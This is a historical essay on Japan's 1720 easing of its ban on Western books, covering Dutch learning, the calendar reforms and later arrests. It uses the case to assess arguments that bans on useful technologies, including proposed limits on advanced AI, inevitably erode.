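Traditional physicians had serious arguments against dissection. Sano Antei, who wrote a refutation of Yamawaki's charts, argued that organs were containers of vital energy and that their functions mattered more than their shapes. In his view, a corpse had no such energy, so dissecting it could teach a physician nothing about how a living body worked. Others said that anatomy did not help anyone treat patients, and at the time they were largely right. Nakayama notes that people assumed Dutch treatments must be better because Dutch anatomy was, but there was no evidence for this, and European medicine was, if anything, more likely to harm the patient.

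Still, Horiuchi describes the book's effect on physicians as a "mini revolution". Ōtsuki Gentaku, a pupil of both Genpaku and Maeno, opened a school of Dutch in Edo. Students came from all over the country, then founded schools at home. Others compiled a dictionary modelled on a Dutch–French one and translated works on internal medicine, botany and chemistry. Some Edo enthusiasts celebrated the Western New Year with European wine.

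### The calendar reforms of 1755 and 1798

The calendar is a better test of the 1720 order than medicine, because the books it allowed covered astronomy but not medicine, and people could check a new calendar against eclipses.

The first attempt to reform the calendar failed. Yoshimune put Nishikawa Masayasu, a son of the astronomer Joken, in charge of a reform based on the Jesuit books in Chinese. Masayasu was not a professional astronomer, but professionals assisted him. After Yoshimune died in 1751, a family of court astronomers in Kyoto tried to win back the emperor's old right to issue the calendar. According to Nakayama, they ignored Yoshimune's aims, and the calendar of 1755 was worse than the one it replaced. Masayasu lost his post. In 1763 the new calendar left out a solar eclipse that several astronomers outside the government had predicted.

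Asada Gōryū, a physician and amateur astronomer, and his followers had access to most of the Jesuit treatises. One of his pupils, Takahashi Yoshitoki, a low-ranking samurai from Osaka, led the successful calendar reform that took effect in 1798. The astronomers now divided the circle into 360 degrees, as Europeans did. In the traditional Chinese system, a degree was the distance the sun moved in a day, so a circle had about 365¼ degrees.

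The order therefore took 78 years to produce the calendar that Yoshimune had wanted. According to the National Diet Library's *View by Topics*, Takahashi modelled the calendar on *Rekishō kōsei kōhen*, a Chinese version of Western astronomy. That book is not among the 19 titles freed in 1720, but inspectors would probably have stopped it under the old practice, so the order may have helped by letting in new books, as Nakamura supposes it did in general. Asada's circle also wanted numbers from Western astronomy, not a new picture of the universe, and fitted European data and methods into the old Chinese framework.

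Dutch learning clearly faced obstacles besides access to books. The shogunate treated the calendar as a matter of prestige, gave the work to hereditary astronomers and kept the technical treatises in manuscript, because it feared criticism from outsiders. Medicine had none of these restraints. Physicians needed no licence, and many made their living from private patients, so they could follow up a new idea without waiting for official approval.

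Some of the newly permitted books did not interest the people most likely to read them. Japan had a lively mathematical tradition in which enthusiasts set each other increasingly hard problems. When Euclid's *Elements* arrived, according to Nakayama, these experts looked only at the diagrams and thought the book elementary. They missed its method of proof, which their own tradition lacked.

### How much did the 1720 order cause?

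Historians disagree about how much the 1720 easing mattered. Nakayama calls Yoshimune's policy change "a watershed in the official recognition of Western science", though he accepts the doubtful story that Nakane Genkei prompted it. EBSCO also treats 1720 as a turning point that led to Dutch learning, and Sakanishi writes that the relaxed policy greatly helped medicine and other sciences.

Other writers put more weight on what came before or after the 1720 order. *Glimpses of medicine in early Japanese-German intercourse* credits the surgeon Caspar Schamberger with starting, around 1650, a lasting interest in Western treatments and a Japanese school of "Caspar-style surgery". De Groot dates the study of Dutch to well before *Kaitai shinsho*. Horiuchi's short history begins with the interpreters, moves on to the physicians of the 1770s, and does not mention the order.

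The case for continuity is stronger in medicine. Kulmus's book was in Dutch, and the order covered only Chinese books. Its Japanese translation, *Kaitai shinsho*, came out of a tradition of Dutch-style surgery that was already seventy years old in 1720, and it appeared 54 years after the order. The clearest link between Yoshimune and the translation is that Aoki taught Maeno Dutch. Aoki had learned the language on the shogun's instruction, not because of the change in the inspectors' rule.

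The order mattered more for astronomy, and it may have had a wider effect by signaling the shogun's interest in Western learning. By asking for Dutch books and questioning Dutch visitors, Yoshimune made such interests respectable, at least for people in his service. But the shogunate never announced the change, so people remained wary of Western learning. Nakayama reports that those who copied the Jesuit books often put false titles on the front pages and avoided quoting the books directly.

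### Inspection after 1720

When a ship brought the *Tianxue chuhan* in 1771, the inspectors recorded 18 works from it and counted the leaves in each, apparently to make sure they missed nothing. The owner, Cheng Jiannan, said the set had got mixed in with ordinary books. He received only a reprimand, though a similar excuse had not helped the owner of the Beijing guidebook in 1695.

Ōba suggests a practical reason. Fewer Chinese ships were coming by then, and they carried the same few merchants, whom the officials knew. One of them, Shen Jingdan, made the voyage at least ten times and often got off lightly when banned books turned up in his cargo. The officials seem to have trusted these men more, but that does not mean they had come to think the religious books harmless.

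They could also ban books again that Yoshimune had allowed, as they did in 1795 with the Jesuit world geography, *Zhifang waiji*, which had been imported only once since the order. (The English translation of Ōba misprints the year as 1775.) Sakanishi reports that the short astronomy book and some other titles were also banned again because they had been on the list before. Sakanishi's date of 1830 for the astronomy book must be wrong, because the source cited for it dates from 1800–1820.

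The office was still operating in 1841, when officials ordered the Chinese biography of Muhammad burned. The case seems to have led the magistrate to ask for the report that historians now rely on for information about earlier bans.

### The arrests of 1828 and 1839

By then the shogunate worried less about what Dutch books contained than about what people did with their knowledge. Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician at the Dutch post, had taught many Japanese medicine and science. As he prepared to leave in 1828, officials found forbidden maps in his luggage. Takahashi Kageyasu, the son of the astronomer who had reformed the calendar, was implicated and died in prison. He was himself an astronomer for the shogunate and had made a world map on its orders.

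The arrests of 1839 grew out of a dispute over foreign ships. In 1837 Japanese guns had driven off the *Morrison*, an American ship trying to return Japanese castaways. The next year the Dutch told the shogunate why the ship had come, but described it as English. The shogunate's judicial council decided that Japan should still drive such ships away. Watanabe Kazan, a senior official of a small coastal domain, began an essay criticising the seclusion policy but found it too inflammatory to finish. His friend Takano Chōei, a physician who had studied under Siebold, wrote another against driving ships away, and copies circulated.

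Torii Yōzō, a shogunal inspector from the family that oversaw official Confucian education, disliked Kazan's circle and had his men gather secret reports on it. The accusations included planning to travel to an uninhabited island and criticizing the government, and investigators used both essays as evidence. The shogunate sentenced Kazan to house arrest and Chōei to life in prison. Kazan killed himself in 1841. Chōei escaped and died in 1850 when officials caught him. A third scholar, Koseki San'ei, killed himself before anyone could arrest him.

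The men in this affair had used European geography to argue about foreign policy, which the shogunate regarded as its own business. None of them was punished for owning a book on science. Horiuchi thinks the arrests did not stop Western studies but probably weakened the networks of scholars and made them less visible.

### The shogunate's own translators

The government that made these arrests was also one of the main employers of scholars of Dutch learning. In 1811, at Takahashi Kageyasu's suggestion, it had set up a translation office within its astronomy bureau. Ōtsuki Gentaku and the interpreter Baba Sajūrō worked there on a Dutch edition of a large household encyclopedia. Koseki also worked for the office, which replaced him with Mitsukuri Genpo when he died in 1839. Takahashi's younger brother took over Takahashi's unfinished work after 1828 and in 1844 completed the official account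 of the calendar their father had reformed.

The shogunate did not necessarily share what it learned. In 1810 Baba translated a work on glassmaking on its orders. The National Diet Library calls his translation the most advanced Japanese text on the subject in the period, but it remained in manuscript.

Foreign ships gave the government a more urgent reason to study the West. Russian and British vessels approached Japan more often after 1800, and a clash with Russians in the north increased interest in geography and military science. In the 1840s, news of China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War sent many lower-ranking samurai to Edo, Nagasaki and Osaka to learn about Western weapons. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the following year.

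Japanese physicians and interpreters had been studying Western science for generations before Perry arrived. His arrival made it a matter of national defence, and the government began to train specialists on a larger scale. In 1856 it created the Bureau for the Inspection of Barbarian Books, which grew out of the translation office of 1811 and taught Western languages and science as well as translating. Despite its name, the bureau was meant to get knowledge out of foreign books, which made it very different from the Inspectorate of Books in Nagasaki.

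Christianity remained illegal throughout. The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new Meiji government kept the ban until 1873, 153 years after Yoshimune's order.

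## Does the case show that a ban on useful technology wears away?

The best-known call for relinquishment comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In an essay for Wired (2000), he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves and spread out of control. He thought computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030. He considered and rejected leaving Earth and building defensive shields. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Because this definition includes limits on knowledge, Japan's ban on Western books is a fair comparison.

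Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by an international treaty in 1972. These weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and went on developing the weapons, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out, so the example is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* that the new technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, some current proposals to ban or limit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would rule out certain abilities for good, but under most of them the limits are expected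 to end one day.

### The erosion argument

The argument against such bans has four steps. A ban on a useful technology has drawbacks that people can see. Rulers respond by granting exceptions. The exceptions create users and experts, who come to rely on the technology and want more of it. In the end so many people depend on it that no government can bring the ban back.

Writers on AI do not seem to have used the 1720 order as an example, so the Japanese version of the argument has to be reconstructed. The book ban left the shogunate with a calendar of doubtful accuracy and hardly anyone who could correct it. Yoshimune let in the books that might help. Astronomers learned from them, physicians and interpreters took up Dutch, and by 1811 the shogunate was employing translators. It could punish individual scholars, as it did when it arrested critics of its foreign policy in 1839, but it still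 needed others with the same skills.

### Kelly's survey of forty bans

The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006) that a ban can only postpone a technology, because whatever one country forbids will thrive in another and eventually return. He looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the previous thousand years, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about 40. A few lasted a century or more, including, by his count, Japan's one-century ban on guns and Ming China's three-century ban on ocean-going exploration ships. When he plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, the later bans were shorter.

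The chart has a serious flaw because Kelly included only bans that had ended. A ban that began in 1950 could appear only if it had lasted 56 years or less, and one that began in 1990 only if it had lasted 16 years or less. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become any shorter. Suppose half of all bans in every period last 20 years and the other half last 200. All the bans that began before 1806 would have ended by 2006, and their average length would be 110 years. Of those that began between 1806 and 1986, only the short ones would have ended, so the average would drop to 20.

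Kelly's chart omits the bans that would count against his conclusion. In 2006 the treaty against biological weapons was 34 years old and the treaty against nuclear tests above ground was 43, but neither could appear on the chart. His other finding, that large-scale bans are rare, shows that governments seldom try to ban a technology, not that they fail when they try.

Japan's book ban would be hard to place on such a chart because its length depends on what counts as the forbidden thing. The ban on Jesuit science began in 1630 and mostly ended 90 years later, in 1720, but the ban on Christian teaching lasted until 1873. At 243 years, it would be one of the longest in Kelly's survey.

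### Mechanize and its critics

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers put in its way "only delay the inevitable". Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the method that the world now uses to smelt aluminium. Their other evidence is bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

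Barnett and colleagues accept that some technologies have stayed unused, but think these cases prove little. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They claim that bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The 1720 order is weak evidence for this claim, because Japan waited 78 years for the better calendar that Yoshimune wanted. Their example of the printing press is closer to the Japanese case, but the outcome in Japan was the opposite. The shogunate kept Christianity down to small hidden groups for more than two centuries by inspecting books and persecuting believers.

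Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, answers Mechanize point by point. His main objection is that nothing could prove the claim wrong, because whenever people hold a technology back, the claim's supporters can say its advantages were not decisive. He also gives examples of people choosing which technologies to pursue. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Governments paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and the United States reached the moon with money that no market would have provided. These are good reasons to doubt that technologies must arrive in a fixed order. But they are mostly examples of people speeding up something they wanted, and none is a ban that lasted. Both sides also have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago's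 own company builds AI meant to keep people economically useful.

AI Impacts gives examples that bear more directly on bans. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but regulation made new plants uneconomical, and the share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, though no law explicitly forbids it. Regulators have almost ended trials in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Most of this evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, so it cannot show that a ban would hold for centuries.

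Governments have also given up weapons they might have built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological weapons, even after an attempt at a treaty had failed, and most of the countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it. These decisions are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace in the history books. But governments dropped some projects because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work, so those cases show little about how a government would treat a technology that plainly works.

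Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, had earlier taken bans more seriously. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he observed that some temporary bans soon end, as the 1974 halt to certain genetic experiments did, but that others harden. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its reactors. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He also thought that keeping such a ban for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, so the two essays do not contradict each other. But the earlier one is a reminder that restrictions can tighten as well as wear away, and Japan's book ban did both.

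### The guns that Japan kept

The usual Japanese example of giving up a technology is firearms. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and hardly used them for over two hundred years, although they had once made some of the best in the world. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock" and thought it proved that people could do so. Writers on both sides of the debate about technology have used the story. Kelly includes it among the bans that ended, and supporters of restraint have cited it as a ban that lasted 250 years.

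Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, and so has David Howell, who studied the role of guns in this period. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises the Japanese research. A decree of 1588 did order villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but in practice officials cared mostly about swords, because wearing them marked a man as a warrior. Surveys from later years show that guns were common in the countryside:

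| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, main areas | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain, main areas | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

In Kumamoto the number of guns rose during the years when, according to Perrin, Japan was giving them up. In Matsumoto the warriors had only 200 guns, far fewer than the villagers. The rebellion of 1637–38, one of the few in which villagers fired on their rulers, did not lead to lasting disarmament. One lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

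Villagers used their guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. The shogunate restricted gun-making and severely punished people who used guns in private quarrels. According to Enomoto, villages kept track of their guns and could refuse one to a person they did not trust, and lords and protesting villagers had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Japan therefore controlled how people used guns for a long time, but it did not give them up. This means that supporters of relinquishment can't use their most famous precedent, which is also one of the longest bans Kelly cites.

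### How well the book ban fits

The ban on Jesuit books was meant to keep out Christianity, and Japan lost the science as a side effect. Yoshimune could admit Euclid without defeating the ban's purpose, so the 1720 order looks more like the correction of an overbroad rule than the collapse of a ban. A limit on AI would be harder to correct in this way. Joy noted that the technologies he feared do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses, and that compliance with a ban is harder to check when forbidden work resembles legitimate work. An inspector in Nagasaki could read a book and tell whether it was a geometry textbook or a catechism, but the same AI system might help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon.

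The books also existed already. Anyone in China could copy them, and Japan could only try to keep them out. AI Impacts argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread, because other countries can copy a finished design. Japan was trying to prevent spread, which is the harder task. Limiting AI systems that nobody has built would be the easier task, but only until somebody built one.

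Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why that moment matters. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett at Mechanize.) Developers make many copies of a model during training, and the files for the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would be in much the same position as the Nagasaki inspectors, except that the model would be easier to copy than the forbidden books, which Japanese scholars had to copy by hand.

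Another difference is that Yoshimune could change the rule alone, while an international limit on AI would need many governments to agree, and any of them might leave. Japan in 1720 also had no foreign rival pressing it to catch up, whereas a country that slowed its AI development alone would risk falling behind. This second difference strengthens the erosion argument, because if a ruler with little to fear from abroad still wanted the forbidden knowledge, competing governments will probably want it more.

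Other parts of the argument fit Japan fairly well. The ban's drawbacks created pressure to ease it, although it took ninety years and a shogun who cared about them. Exceptions also created expertise, most clearly when Aoki learned Dutch for Yoshimune and later taught it to others.

The last step, that a ban becomes hard to restore, is only partly true of Japan. Officials banned a few of the freed books again, but they do not seem to have tried to bring back the whole ban on Jesuit science. Doing so after 1798 would have made little sense, because their own calendar relied on European astronomy. The ban on Christianity stayed in force after the shogunate fell.

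So Japan's rulers eased the restriction where they saw a benefit and no longer saw much danger, and kept it where they still believed in the danger. AI Impacts expects something similar of any very long ban. It argues that an institution can last for centuries only if each generation convinces the next that it is worth keeping, and that force cannot make up for a loss of belief.

### Is delay enough?

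Kelly and Mechanize both accept that bans can delay a technology. Many people who want to limit AI are asking for time to make it safe, and for them a delay of fifty years, or even ten, could be a success. The objection that bans "only" delay a technology is much stronger against people who think it must never exist.

The delay still has to last long enough to be useful. Peter Barnett describes a plan in which governments ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power, and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. This limit could wear away even if no government granted an exception. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, and estimates of how much less range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A system that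 needs 10,000 chips today would then need about 41, which is few enough to hide.

Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well. AI Impacts is more hopeful, and expects this kind of progress to slow sharply during a long pause as money and talent move to other industries. That seems likely for private companies, but a government that feared its rivals might keep funding the research in secret.

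Barnett also describes a modern form of the erosion argument. As people come to rely on AI at work and at home, and as investors bet on further progress, a government that wants to stop will have more to give up and face more opposition. *The Closing Window* rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, though less so than progress in training methods, which it calls almost impossible to undo. The suggested remedy is to let people keep using existing AI systems that are not catastrophically dangerous, while forbidding the training of more powerful ones. This would make the ban less of a burden from the start, whereas Japan eased its ban only in 1720.

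Finke asks whether governments could also plan the end of a limit in advance. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets out criteria for ending the treaty itself. Their exit terms mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early. Finke proposes that an agreement on AI should run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for easing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken.

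This plan would make easing a deliberate decision instead of a series of concessions. But extending the limits requires agreement, so a government that wanted them to end might only have to refuse until the five years were over. Finke also warns that companies would work to meet the conditions on paper, regardless of what the conditions were for, and that opponents of AI might try to keep the limits in place once they were no longer necessary.

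The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safe. In 2023 Matthew Barnett expected governments to keep extending a temporary pause because nobody knew how to prove that a new AI system was safe, and Finke still calls how to judge safety an open problem. Yoshimune's inspectors had a much simpler test, whether a book promoted Christianity, but they still kept out the treatise on the gnomon, which they knew was harmless.
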